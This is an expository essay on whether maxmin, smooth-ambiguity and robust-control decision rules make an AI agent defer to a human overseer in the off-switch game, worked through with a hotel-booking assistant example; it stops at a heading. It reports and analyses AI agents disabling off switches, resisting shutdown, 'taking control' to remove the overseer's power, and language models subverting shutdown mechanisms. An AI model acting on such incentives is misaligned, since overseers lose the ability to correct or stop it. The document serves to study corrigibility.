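# Do ambiguity-averse and robust decision rules make AI agents defer to human oversight?

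## What do deferring and fearing a wrong model mean for an artificial agent?

Human oversight of an artificial agent means that a person, the overseer, can approve or reject the agent's proposed actions or switch the agent off. This power is of little use if the agent works around it, and AI safety researchers have long argued that a capable agent would have reason to do so. Whatever quantity an agent maximises, it will usually get more of it by staying switched on and keeping its present goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates with correction by its makers despite these default incentives. Ideally, they write, such a system would somehow understand that it may be flawed.

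One possible remedy is for the agent to allow that its own goal or its picture of the situation may be wrong. Somebody else's judgement then becomes useful to it, which might give it a reason to leave the off switch alone. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has several rules for decision-makers who distrust their own models. A small game can be used to work out whether an agent that follows one of these rules would defer to its overseer.

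### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem to a robot, a human and a single action that the robot might carry out. Write U for what the action is worth to the human. The robot's payoff is the same number, because its only aim is to serve her. She cannot write her preferences down in full, but she can tell whether a given proposal is good or bad for her. The robot has only a probability distribution over U. It moves first and has three moves, with these payoffs:

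| The agent's move | Overseer would approve | Overseer would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Defer | U | 0 |
| Act without asking | U | U |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |

An agent defers when it proposes an action, waits, and lets the overseer's answer settle whether the action happens. It acts without asking when it carries out the action and bypasses her, for example by disabling the off switch. An agent could also hear her answer and then decide for itself, which is advisory deference. The difference between binding and advisory deference doesn't matter in the original game, so "defer" will mean the binding kind unless the text says otherwise.

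Suppose the overseer is perfectly rational, so she approves the action exactly when U is zero or more. Deferring then keeps every good outcome and replaces every bad one with zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an agent which maximises expected utility (the probability-weighted average of its payoffs) never does worse by deferring than by either of the other moves. Deferring is strictly best if the agent gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. They compare this result to the value-of-information theorem that free information never lowers a rational chooser's expected payoff. Here, the agent learns from the overseer's answer whether U is positive or negative, which is all it needs to know.

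*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through a simple example from Russell. An AI assistant, Rob, can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from -40 to 60. The average is 10, so booking outright has an expected value of 10, while doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob instead defers by proposing the booking, Alice will approve with probability 0.6, and in those cases the booking is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses and the payoff is 0. Deferring therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18.

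The value of an action can be split into an expected gain, G, and an expected loss, L. G is the average of U with every negative value counted as zero, and L is the average size of the harm with every positive value counted as zero. For this booking, G is 18. The bad cases have probability 0.4 and an average size of 20, so L is 8. Acting without asking is worth G − L, or 10. Deferring to an overseer who never errs avoids the loss, so it is worth G. Deferring is therefore worth L more than acting and G more than switching off, which is worth zero. Its advantage over the better of these two alternatives is the smaller of G and L, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the robot's incentive to let itself be switched off.

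The theorem also covers an agent that is nearly sure it should act. If Rob's distribution runs from -10 to 90, Alice wants the hotel with probability 0.9. Booking outright is worth 40 and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so G is 40.5 and L is 0.5. Deferring is still Rob's best option, but its advantage over booking has shrunk from 8 to 0.5. A more pessimistic Rob, with a range from -60 to 40, would not book on its own initiative. Its best alternative to deferring is switching off, and deferring is better because Alice might say yes.

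| Rob's range for U | G | L | Act without asking | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -40 to 60 | 18 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| -10 to 90 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 0 | 40.5 |
| -60 to 40 | 8 | 18 | -10 | 0 | 8 |

The game has no penalty for asking, and a small one would erase the confident Rob's 0.5 lead. If a question to Alice lowered the payoff by one unit, the confident Rob would book without asking (40 against 39.5), while the first Rob would still ask (17 against 10). In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) proved the theorem again for a robot that learns the human's preferences from a record of her choices. They found the same weakness in that setting. Once messages carry a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty about her preferences never defers, even to a perfectly rational human.

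The proof also holds only if the overseer's answer depends on U. If Alice decided by tossing a coin, deferring in the first example would be worth 5, half of 10, which is less than booking. In general, if the answer is unrelated to U, deferring amounts to choosing at random between acting and switching off, which is never worth more than the better of the two. This is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish a robot that a human switches off from one that is struck by lightning.

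### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

Rob does not know what Alice wants, but it has one probability distribution over what she might want and calculates as though that distribution were correct. Economists call this risk and distinguish it from two deeper kinds of uncertainty. Aydogan, Berger and colleagues built an experiment around this distinction in *Three Layers of Uncertainty*, in which they drew one card at random from decks of black and red cards.

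A bet on drawing a black card from a deck that is half black and half red involves only risk, because the colour is unknown but the odds are known. If the deck is either 25% or 75% black, and the bettor isn't told which is more likely, the bet also involves ambiguity. Ambiguity is uncertainty about which of several probability models is right, with no agreed probabilities over them. If the proportion is probably one of those two but could be some other figure that nobody has mentioned, there may also be misspecification, which means that none of the models under consideration is right.

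In the main experiment, 125 university students bet on cards and could win €20 or nothing on each bet. On average they were willing to give up 8.4% of their expected payoff to avoid ambiguity, and a further 5.3% to avoid possible misspecification. A follow-up with risk professionals supported the main conclusions. The results are some evidence that ambiguity and misspecification are distinct kinds of doubt in practice as well as in theory, but they do not settle how an artificial agent ought to choose.

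The third kind, misspecification, has had less attention from theorists. Much formal work follows the statistician Abraham Wald in assuming that the decision maker's list of models includes the correct one. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption. Its decision maker has a scientific or practical reason for each model on the list but suspects that all of them are approximations, and so also considers other probability distributions that have no such reason behind them. The further one of these is from the list, the less it counts. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, describe ambiguity as uncertainty about how much weight each model deserves, and misspecification as uncertainty about whether the models' own predictions are right.

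Rob faces ambiguity about the hotel if he has two models of Alice and no basis for assigning odds between them. Suppose one model is based on her past holidays and gives a range from -40 to 60, while the other is based on reviews by similar travellers and gives a range from -10 to 90. G and L are then 18 and 8 under the first model and 40.5 and 0.5 under the second, and the booking has no single expected value unless Rob adopts a rule for combining them. Misspecification could arise if the only free room is on the thirtieth floor and Alice is terrified of lifts. The true value might then be -200, which neither model allows for, so both would be misspecified.

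An agent "fears" a wrong model if its decision rule gives extra weight to the models under which an option does badly. The maxmin rule, for instance, scores each option by its expected payoff under the model that is worst for that option. No emotion is involved, and the agent need not believe that the bad model is the likely one.

### What the agent can be wrong about

An agent's doubts can differ in what they are about as well as in how deep they go. An agent playing the off-switch game can be wrong about its objective, the world or the overseer, and these errors affect its three moves differently.

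The off-switch game was designed for a robot that does not know exactly what the human values, but the theorem protects her only to the extent that the robot's distribution allows for the mistake. If Rob's range runs from 10 to 90, L is zero and acting and deferring are both worth 50, so any downside to asking, however small, tips the choice towards booking. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed scenarios of this general sort, in which programmers' errors in the robot's reward function remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) Soares and colleagues had raised a similar worry earlier. They imagine a system built to maximise people's internal satisfaction and unsure only about what produces it. Such a system would have reason to learn whether opiates or stimulants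 work better, but because it is uncertain only within the wrong set of goals, they would still expect it to resist being switched off by people who want the drugging to stop.

Errors about the world can arise even when the objective is perfectly clear. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot which knew the human's preferences exactly could still need an off switch, because it might lack some fact that she has and choose a course that she knows to be disastrous. Missing facts can also weigh against deferring. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant asked to delete files with a piece of code. The code suits either the old or the new version of the user's operating system. Only the assistant can see which kind of code it has, and only the user knows which version she is running. All four combinations are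 equally likely:

| User's system | Old-style code | New-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | -5 |
| New version | -1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse on the old system and approve on the new one, for an average payoff of 1. If it runs old-style code without asking and asks only about new-style code, the average rises to 1.75. The user is perfectly rational and both players want the same thing, but the best joint plan still has the assistant act without asking her half the time, because she lacks information about the code. The original theorem excludes this case by assuming that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows.

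The remaining source of error is the agent's model of its overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. Most overseers are more reliable than a toddler, but the agent still has to estimate how reliable they are, and it can be wrong. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) separates this error from error in the objective by studying robots with a mistaken model of what the human cares about and robots with a mistaken model of how rational the human is.

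A wrong objective changes G and L, and therefore the values of both acting and deferring, whereas a wrong model of the overseer changes only the value of deferring. So if the agent is uncertain only about the overseer, a cautious rule will lower the value of deferring and leave the values of the other two moves unchanged.

### Three ways to hedge

An agent that may have the wrong model can guard against the error by deferring to its overseer. It can also switch itself off, which in this game guarantees a payoff of zero whichever model is right. Or it can take control, acting without asking in a way that also removes the overseer's power to intervene later, so that her mistakes can no longer reduce its payoff. A cautious agent could do any of these, and its choice may depend less on its decision rule than on where it expects the error to be.

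It also depends on whether switching off is safe. In the game, switching off has a payoff of zero by definition. Soares and colleagues ask what shutdown should mean for an agent halfway through constructing a building, when halting all the heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby. For that agent, the worst case might come from shutting down.

The question matters in practice because the theorem was meant as a step towards AI that people can control. Russell calls the off-switch problem the core of the problem of controlling intelligent systems, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that machines with an appropriate level of uncertainty about their objectives would be safer. Benavoli and colleagues describe experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models from 2025, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish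 a task. It is uncertain how much we can learn about such models from decision theory because, as Neth points out, nothing in their transformer architecture obviously corresponds to a rule like maximising expected utility.

Researchers have also proposed routes to control other than uncertainty about preferences. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) derives corrigible behaviour in a version of the game from a small set of specified utilities, and *The Oversight Game* (2025) deals with when to use limited human oversight, without having the agent learn the human's preferences. The original theorem, which derives deference from uncertainty, assumes an expected-utility maximiser with a single probability distribution. Designers may well want more cautious agents, and Neth argues that the guarantee of deference no longer holds for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves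 left the effects of misspecification to future work, along with the design of robots whose choices hold up across a range of possible human behaviour.

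## How do maxmin, robust-control and model-averaging rules score an action?

Rob has two models of the hotel booking. Model A, based on reviews, spreads the value evenly from -10 to 90, with an average of 40. Model B, based on Alice's past holidays, spreads it evenly from -40 to 60, with an average of 10. In this example, Rob gives the two models equal weight. A decision rule combines them into a single score for booking without asking, which Rob can compare with the zero it gets by switching off. Depending on the rule, the score ranges from 25 down to about -8.

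Much depends on whether the agent fears ambiguity, misspecification or both.

### Doubt about which model is right

Bayesian averaging involves neither doubt. The agent works out the expected payoff under each model (written E_A[U] for model A) and averages the results using the weights:

score = w(A) × E_A[U] + w(B) × E_B[U] = 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25

An agent that scores options this way is neutral towards ambiguity, meaning that it treats uncertainty about which model is right the same way it treats uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin.

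The maxmin rule ignores the weights and uses only the least favourable model on the list, Q:

score = min over q in Q of E_q[U] = min(40, 10) = 10

The score would still be 10 if Rob were 99% sure of model A. Wald had used this kind of worst-case reasoning in statistics, and Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the rule its standard foundation in *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior* (1989). The first of their two most important axioms is that the ranking of two options never changes when each is mixed with the same sure payoff in the same proportion. The second, uncertainty aversion, is that an agent which is indifferent between two options finds a mixture of them at least as good as either, because the mixture is a hedge. They proved that an agent satisfies these axioms and three routine ones exactly when it maximises its minimum expected payoff over some set of models.

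Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that lies between averaging and maxmin. The agent again finds the expected payoff under each model, but it passes each of these through a function φ before averaging. If φ is concave, meaning that it flattens out as payoffs rise, a bad model lowers the score by more than an equally good one raises it. With an exponential φ, the rule can be written in payoff units as

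score = −ξ log( w(A) × exp(−E_A[U]/ξ) + w(B) × exp(−E_B[U]/ξ) )

where log is the natural logarithm and a small ξ means strong aversion to ambiguity. With ξ = 10, the booking scores about 16.4. As ξ grows the score rises towards the Bayesian 25, and as ξ shrinks towards zero it falls towards the maxmin 10.

In an earlier draft with the same title, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002) argued that maxmin, unlike their smooth rule, doesn't separate an agent's beliefs from its dislike of ambiguity. If one maxmin agent has a longer list of models than another, it might have different information or just be more fearful, and the list alone doesn't settle which. In the smooth rule, the weights represent the agent's beliefs and φ represents how much it dislikes ambiguity. Their axioms relied on hard-to-observe bets about which model is right. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive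 Uncertainty*, later derived the rule from choices between ordinary uncertain options.

### Doubt about the models themselves

All three rules score actions as though one of the listed models were exactly right. Maxmin does this despite its pessimism. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call a maxmin agent "misspecification neutral" because it chooses this way even if it knows that every model on its list is an approximation.

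The multiplier rule comes from engineering. From the mid-1970s, control theorists found that policies designed for a model they assumed was correct sometimes performed much worse than they should, so they began to design for a neighbourhood of models around it. In *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, Hansen and Sargent (2001) set out to adapt these methods to economic agents. The agent has one reference model, q, and considers every distortion of it, but gives larger distortions less weight.

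The size of a distortion is its relative entropy. Suppose outcomes really come from a distribution p. For each outcome, take the logarithm of how many times likelier it is under p than under q, and then average over outcomes drawn from p:

R(p‖q) = E_p[ log(p/q) ]

Relative entropy is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. Under model B, for example, Alice wants the hotel with probability 0.6. If we compare models only on whether she wants it, a rival model with probability 0.4 has a relative entropy of 0.08, and one with probability 0.1 has 0.55. Relative entropy also measures how quickly evidence would reveal the difference, since it is the average amount by which each observation favours p over q. It is infinite if p allows something that is impossible under q.

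The multiplier rule then scores an option by

score = min over p of ( E_p[U] + θ R(p‖q) ) = −θ log E_q[exp(−U/θ)]

The left-hand formula can be read as a game against an imaginary opponent, who picks the distribution p to hurt the agent but incurs a penalty of θ for each unit of relative entropy. If θ is small, the opponent can distort the reference model with little penalty, so the agent is very cautious. If θ is infinite, the opponent can't distort it at all, and the rule reduces to expected utility. The right-hand formula involves only the reference model, so the agent doesn't have to search over distributions. Strzalecki (2011) uses this formula to derive the rule from axioms in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*.

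In model B with θ = 20, the opponent does best by shifting probability steadily towards low payoffs. This lowers the chance that Alice wants the hotel from 60% to 13%, and the expected payoff becomes -20.7. The distortion has a relative entropy of 0.65, so the penalty is 20 × 0.65 = 13.0 and the score is -20.7 + 13.0 = -7.7. The same calculation for model A gives 22.3. Each score is 17.7 below its model's average payoff, because the rule penalises spread and the two ranges are equally wide. For large θ, the score is close to the average minus the variance divided by 2θ. For model B, this approximation gives 5.83 at θ = 100, where the exact score is 5.87, but at θ = 20 it is too low (-10.8 instead of -7.7).

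The score also guarantees a minimum expected payoff. Hansen and Sargent's bound implies that, in this setting, the expected payoff is never less than the score minus θ R(p‖q), whatever the true distribution p. If Rob starts from model B with θ = 20, its expected payoff is therefore at least −7.7 − 20R. A lower θ reduces the score, but the guarantee then weakens more slowly as the true distribution moves away from the model.

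### Combining the two doubts

The multiplier rule starts from one model and Rob has two. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues apply it to each model on the list and keep the worst result:

score = min over q in Q of −θ log E_q[exp(−U/θ)]

The booking scores -7.7, the smaller of 22.3 and -7.7. Equivalently, the imaginary opponent may pick any distribution but incurs a penalty based on that distribution's distance from the nearest listed model. One of the axioms behind this criterion is "caution", which says that the agent takes a sure alternative over an uncertain option unless the uncertain option is better under every model, after allowing for the model's possible errors. The sure alternative to booking is switching off. After this allowance, booking is still better under model A but not under model B, so a cautious Rob does not book the hotel.

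Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, averages the multiplier scores instead of taking the worst:

score = w(A) × 22.3 + w(B) × (-7.7) = 7.3

Lanzani describes an agent that uses this rule, average robust control, as concerned about misspecification but neutral towards ambiguity. The agent suspects that both models are wrong but trusts the weights it gives them.

Another option is to blend the models into a single 50:50 mixture and apply the multiplier rule to that. Hansen and Miao (2018) analyse this version in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*. The booking then scores 2.2, less than under average robust control, because the opponent can now shift weight from model A to model B as well as distort each model. Hansen and Miao also find that restricting the opponent to changing the weights gives exactly the exponential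 version of smooth ambiguity. With ξ = 10, this opponent raises the weight on model B from 50% to 95%, which lowers the expected payoff to 11.4. Adding the penalty of 5.0 gives a score of 16.4.

The smooth rule therefore expresses a fear of wrong weights in the same way that the multiplier rule expresses a fear of wrong models. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues put both into one formula. The agent computes a multiplier score for each model using θ, and then combines these scores with the smooth rule using ξ. The other rules are special or limiting cases:

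| Rule | Fear of wrong weights | Fear of wrong models | Score of booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian averaging | none (ξ infinite) | none (θ infinite) | 25 |
| Smooth ambiguity | ξ = 10 | none | 16.4 |
| Maxmin | extreme (ξ near 0) | none | 10 |
| Average robust control | none | θ = 20 | 7.3 |
| Both fears, moderate | ξ = 10 | θ = 20 | -1.2 |
| Set of models plus misspecification | extreme | θ = 20 | -7.7 |

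Fear of wrong weights can lower the score by at most 15, because the least favourable weights put everything on model B. Fear of wrong models lowers it by 17.7 at θ = 20 and could lower it by as much as 50, because each model's score falls to its lowest possible payoff as θ approaches zero. The reduction is 17.7 in every row because the two models in this example differ only in where their ranges start. If model B's range were also wider than model A's, fear of wrong models would lower the worst score more than the average score.

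### Errors outside every listed model

The top three rules in the table can't account for an error that none of the models describes. Suppose the hotel stands beside a building site that neither the reviews nor Alice's past holidays reveal, and the booking is really worth between -40 and 0. Its expected value is then -20, but Rob's averaging, smooth and maxmin scores are still 25, 16.4 and 10. The rules with a finite θ do include this possibility. The new distribution has a relative entropy of 0.92 from model B, so it enters the minimisation as -20 + 18.3 = -1.7, although another distortion gives the minimum.

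This protection covers only outcomes that are possible under at least one of the models. The payoff of -200 from the thirtieth-floor room that terrifies Alice is impossible under both models, so any distribution that gives it positive probability has infinite relative entropy, and even a very fearful multiplier agent gives it no weight. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues build this limit into their main criterion with an axiom that requires the agent to be indifferent between two options if they are the same with certainty under every listed model. They note that dropping the axiom would allow other measures of distance, which need not impose an infinite penalty on outcomes that are impossible under the models.

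A designer can also include the disaster in a model. If model B includes a one-in-ten-thousand chance of -200, the maxmin score falls only from 10 to 9.98. The score under the criterion that adds fear of misspecification falls from -7.7 to -26.0, because the imaginary opponent can now inflate the tiny probability. Scores under these rules can therefore depend heavily on whether somebody thought to give a disaster any probability at all.

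### Choosing θ and the list of models

For the two rules that apply θ to each model separately, the scores vary as follows:

| θ | Average robust control | Set of models plus misspecification |
|---|---|---|
| infinite | 25 | 10 |
| 100 | 20.9 | 5.9 |
| 40 | 15.1 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 7.3 | -7.7 |
| 5 | -10.0 | -25.0 |

Under the more cautious criterion, booking becomes worse than switching off when θ drops just below 40. No value of θ is inherently natural, partly because θ is in the same units as the payoff. Strzalecki's uniqueness result implies that a designer who multiplies every payoff by ten must also multiply θ by ten to keep the agent's choices the same.

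Strzalecki suggests measuring θ from bets on two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. In this model, an agent applies ordinary expected utility to the known urn and the multiplier rule to the unknown one, so the difference between how much it values the same bet on each urn reveals θ. If the prize is worth 100 units of payoff, a bet on red from the known urn is worth 50. On the unknown urn, an agent with θ = 100 values the bet at 38, and one with θ = 20 values it at less than 14. The students in the card experiment by Aydogan and colleagues gave up only 8.4% of their expected payoff to avoid ambiguity, although their bets were somewhat different. By human standards, a Rob with θ = 20 looks extremely averse to ambiguity. A designer need not copy human attitudes, but can use bets like these to interpret a value of θ.

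Hansen and Sargent prefer to base θ on data. For a given θ, they find the worst-case model and calculate how often a statistical test would confuse it with the reference model, given the available data. If the models were identical, the test would be wrong half the time. In a model of monetary policy with 147 observations, they found an error rate of 25% for one setting, and concluded that a central bank could reasonably want protection against a distortion that hard to detect. For Rob's model B with θ = 20, a test would be wrong about 26% of the time with one past booking, but less than 8% of the time with ten. So θ = 20 is easier to defend for an assistant that has just met Alice than for one that has served her for years. Lanzani also lets the fear itself depend on how well the models have explained past observations.

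A designer also cannot assume that a parameter that works in one setting will suit another. Hansen and Miao show that the smooth rule's adjustment for ambiguity shrinks toward zero as an agent applies it over shorter periods with a fixed parameter. Suppose Alice's stay lasts ten nights and Rob scores each night separately, with a tenth of the payoff at stake each time. With ξ = 10 for every night, the scores total 23.9, close to the Bayesian 25, whereas the single booking scored 16.4. Hansen and Miao recommend scaling the parameter with the length of the period, which here means setting ξ = 1 per night and brings the total back to 16.4.

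The designer also has to decide which models belong on the list. Gilboa and Schmeidler infer the list from an agent's choices, which doesn't help someone who is designing the agent, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues take it as given. The choice of models matters a lot for maxmin, because an extra model can lower an option's score but never raise it. Suppose one angry review leads Rob to add a model C with a range from -100 to 0 and a weight of 2%. The averaging score falls from 25 to 23.5, the smooth score from 16.4 to -11.5, and the maxmin score from 10 to -50.

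A designer could instead apply maxmin to every distribution within a fixed relative entropy of a reference model. Strzalecki calls these constraint preferences. With a limit of 0.65 around model B, the booking scores -20.7, which is the expected payoff under the worst-case distortion above, without the penalty added back. This maxmin rule does respond to unlisted models, though the designer still has to pick the limit. Economists mostly use the multiplier version because its mathematics is easier.

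If none of the models is right, it makes no sense for Rob to give model A a 50% probability of being right. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest reading model A's weight as the probability that it is the listed model closest to the truth.

### The sure-thing objection

The main objection to ambiguity aversion concerns an axiom of the statistician Leonard Savage, the sure-thing principle. If two options have the same payoff in some event, that shared payoff should not affect which of them an agent prefers. Consider an urn in which a third of the balls are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Klibanoff and colleagues use four bets of this form, based on an example by Daniel Ellsberg:

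| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Maxmin score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| g | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| f′ | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.3 |
| g′ | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.7 |

The second pair of bets adds a prize of 10 for yellow to each bet in the first pair. A maxmin agent prefers f to g but g′ to f′, so adding the same prize to both bets reverses its preference. Each time, the agent avoids the unknown proportion by choosing the bet with known odds, which is red in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second.

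*The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2009) argues that anyone who accepts such choices as rational must also accept behaviour most economists would consider absurd, including sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs and aversion to information. Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* replies that these seemingly unreasonable implications result from basic trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. Klibanoff and colleagues concede that the case for violating the principle is debatable, but expect many people who are unsure of the odds to stand by their choices after reflection.

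The objection does not apply equally to all the rules. Bayesian averaging satisfies the sure-thing principle, and Strzalecki proved that the multiplier rule with a single reference model does too. But this also means that if an agent never faces bets with objectively known odds, its choices under the multiplier rule are identical to those of an expected-utility maximiser who fully trusts the model but is more risk-averse. An observer could not tell whether the agent distrusts its model or is only averse to risk.

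## Do these rules favour deferring when the overseer never errs?

If Alice never errs, she lets every good booking through and stops every bad one. In every case, deferring to her therefore pays

max(U, 0)

which is never less than U and never less than zero.

One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible state and better in at least one. Deferring dominates acting if the booking could be bad, and it dominates switching off if the booking could be good. This comparison doesn't use probabilities, so it holds under model A, model B and a true distribution that Rob has never thought of. It also covers the thirtieth-floor room worth -200, which neither model allows for, because if Rob defers, Alice refuses the room and the payoff is zero.

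The source of the agent's beliefs doesn't matter either. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot uses a machine-learning model to estimate the human's utilities from her messages, and the proof again shows that it never disables the switch if she is fully rational. The argument also holds when shutdown isn't worth zero. If switching off were worth -30 and Alice approved the booking whenever it was worth more than that, deferring would yield the larger of U and -30.

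An agent could therefore prefer another move only if its decision rule sometimes ranks an option below one that it dominates.

### Which rules respect dominance?

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues treat respect for dominance, which they call monotonicity, as a basic condition on preferences. It requires that if one option is at least as good as another in every state, it must rank at least as high. All the rules in the earlier table satisfy this condition.

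- **Bayesian averaging.** Under each model, the expected payoff of deferring is at least that of acting and at least zero. Averaging with fixed weights preserves this order.
- **Maxmin.** Take the model that is worst for deferring. Acting does no better than deferring under that model, and its own worst case may be lower still.
- **Smooth ambiguity.** The function φ is increasing, so the option with the higher expected payoff under every model also has the higher score.
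- **The multiplier rule.** The imaginary opponent's penalty depends on the distribution p and not on the option. For any p, the payoff plus penalty is at least as high for deferring as for acting, so the minimum is too.

In *Comparative Statics for the Subjective*, Whitmeyer (2025) gives short proofs of this kind for the smooth rule and for a family of rules that includes the multiplier rule. The proofs are for the strict version, in which an option with a higher payoff in every state scores strictly higher, but the same steps work for the weak version. The combined rules average multiplier scores, take the worst of them or pass them through φ, and each of these operations preserves the order.

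The scores below use equal weights for models A and B, with ξ = 10 and θ = 20. Switching off always scores zero.

| Rule | Defer | Act without asking | Lead over the next best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian averaging | 29.25 | 25 | 4.25 |
| Smooth ambiguity | 23.9 | 16.4 | 7.5 |
| Maxmin | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Average robust control | 17.4 | 7.3 | 10.1 |
| Both fears, moderate | 15.2 | -1.2 | 15.2 |
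| Set of models plus misspecification | 10.6 | -7.7 | 10.6 |

The rules in the first three rows use only G and L from each model. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) shows that an expected-utility maximiser can calculate the value of all three moves from five numbers, whatever the shape of its beliefs. Two describe how reliable the overseer is. The other three, which determine G and L, are the chance that the action is good, its average value when good and its average value when bad. The multiplier rules also depend on how the payoffs are spread within each model.

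### Rules that penalise spread directly

Some plausible-looking rules do violate dominance. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) discusses a standard example with four equally likely states. One option pays 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the other pays 1, 2, 3 or 5. The second is never worse and pays more in one state, but an agent that scores options by their average minus their variance prefers the first, because the extra unit raises the variance more than the average.

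The same thing can happen in the off-switch game. Suppose a designer replaces the multiplier score with its large-θ approximation, the average minus the variance divided by 2θ, for every value of θ. Under model B, deferring has an average of 18 and a variance of 396. With θ = 5, the approximation gives deferring a score of -21.6, so Rob would switch itself off rather than let Alice decide, even though the payoff from deferring is never below zero. The exact multiplier score is 4.0. According to a condition that Wang and colleagues take from earlier work, the approximation is safe when no option being compared has a payoff more than θ above its own average. For the hotel under model B, this requires θ to be at least 50.

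A penalty for disagreement between models can also wrongly favour acting over deferring. Suppose Rob gives equal weight to model B and to a model with a range from 0 to 20. Booking is worth 10 under both models, while deferring is worth 18 under model B and 10 under the other. If Rob subtracts the variance across models from the average, deferring scores 14 − 16 = −2 and booking scores 10, so Rob books without asking. The smooth rule also penalises disagreement between models, but it never ranks booking above deferring when deferring is worth at least as much under every model.

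### Fear of a wrong objective can strengthen the preference

If Rob trusts model A completely, deferring is worth only 0.5 more than acting. If he also considers model B and uses maxmin, the difference rises to 8 (18 against 10), because the worst case for both moves is then model B, where the expected loss L from an unchecked booking is 8 instead of 0.5. The difference would be less than 0.6 for a Bayesian who was 99% sure of model A, but under maxmin it is 8 however confident Rob is in model A.

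Fear of misspecification has a similar effect up to a point. If Rob starts from model A alone and applies the multiplier rule, the lead grows from 0.5 to 1.9 at θ = 20 and 4.5 at θ = 5. It falls back to 2.2 by θ = 1, where acting scores below zero and switching off is therefore the best alternative to deferring. As θ shrinks further, the opponent puts more probability on cases where Alice refuses, and the score of deferring falls towards zero.

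So pessimism about the objective counts against acting much more than against deferring, but it also reduces what the agent expects to gain by deferring. In the extreme case, an agent looks only at the worst possible outcome of each move and ignores probabilities. *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types using the MINthenMAX Decision Model* (2016) derives this rule from Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms plus two more. If the action could be bad, the worst outcome of deferring is that Alice refuses. That outcome is worth zero, the same as switching off, so the agent is indifferent between deferring and switching off.

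### What maxmin loses

Maxmin agents can lose the strict preference for deferring that the original theorem gives to any agent unsure whether the action is good or bad. Suppose one of Rob's models puts the action's value between 0 and 20, and the other puts it between -10 and 90. Acting is worth 10 under the first model and 40 under the second, while deferring is worth 10 and 40.5. Maxmin scores each move by its lowest expected value, which here comes from the first model, so both moves score 10 and Rob is indifferent. Deferring does better only when the action's value is negative, which the first model rules out.

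In *Revealed Convex Preference*, Quah and Tang (2026) make the general point that many ambiguity-sensitive rules guarantee a strict preference only for an option that is better in every state. Deferring never meets this standard, because it is only as good as acting when the action is good. By contrast, *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (2026) has an axiom requiring a strict preference for an option that is at least as good in every state and better in even one.

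The table pairs model A with different second models to show how much the result depends on which models are on the list. The last two columns give the most payoff Rob would give up in order to ask.

| Model added to A | Defer (maxmin) | Act (maxmin) | Highest price, maxmin | Highest price, Bayesian with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40.5 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| -40 to 60 | 18 | 10 | 8 | 4.25 |
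| 0 to 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| -100 to 0 | 0 | -50 | 0 | 20.25 |

In the last row the booking is never good under the added model, so deferring ties with switching off at zero. The Bayesian strictly prefers deferring in every row, because every model with positive weight contributes to the average. Adding misspecification to the set of models doesn't break the tie in the third row, because bad outcomes are impossible under the model from 0 to 20 and the opponent cannot introduce them. At θ = 20 both moves score 9.2. Under the smooth rule with ξ = 10, deferring is still strictly better in that row, but by only 0.02.

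The ties do not arise for a maxmin agent if every model on a finite list gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. G and L are then positive under every model, so deferring scores more than zero. Deferring also beats acting, because acting is worth strictly less under the model that sets deferring's score. A Bayesian needs only one weighted model that gives some probability to a good outcome and one that gives some to a bad outcome.

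### A small cost of asking

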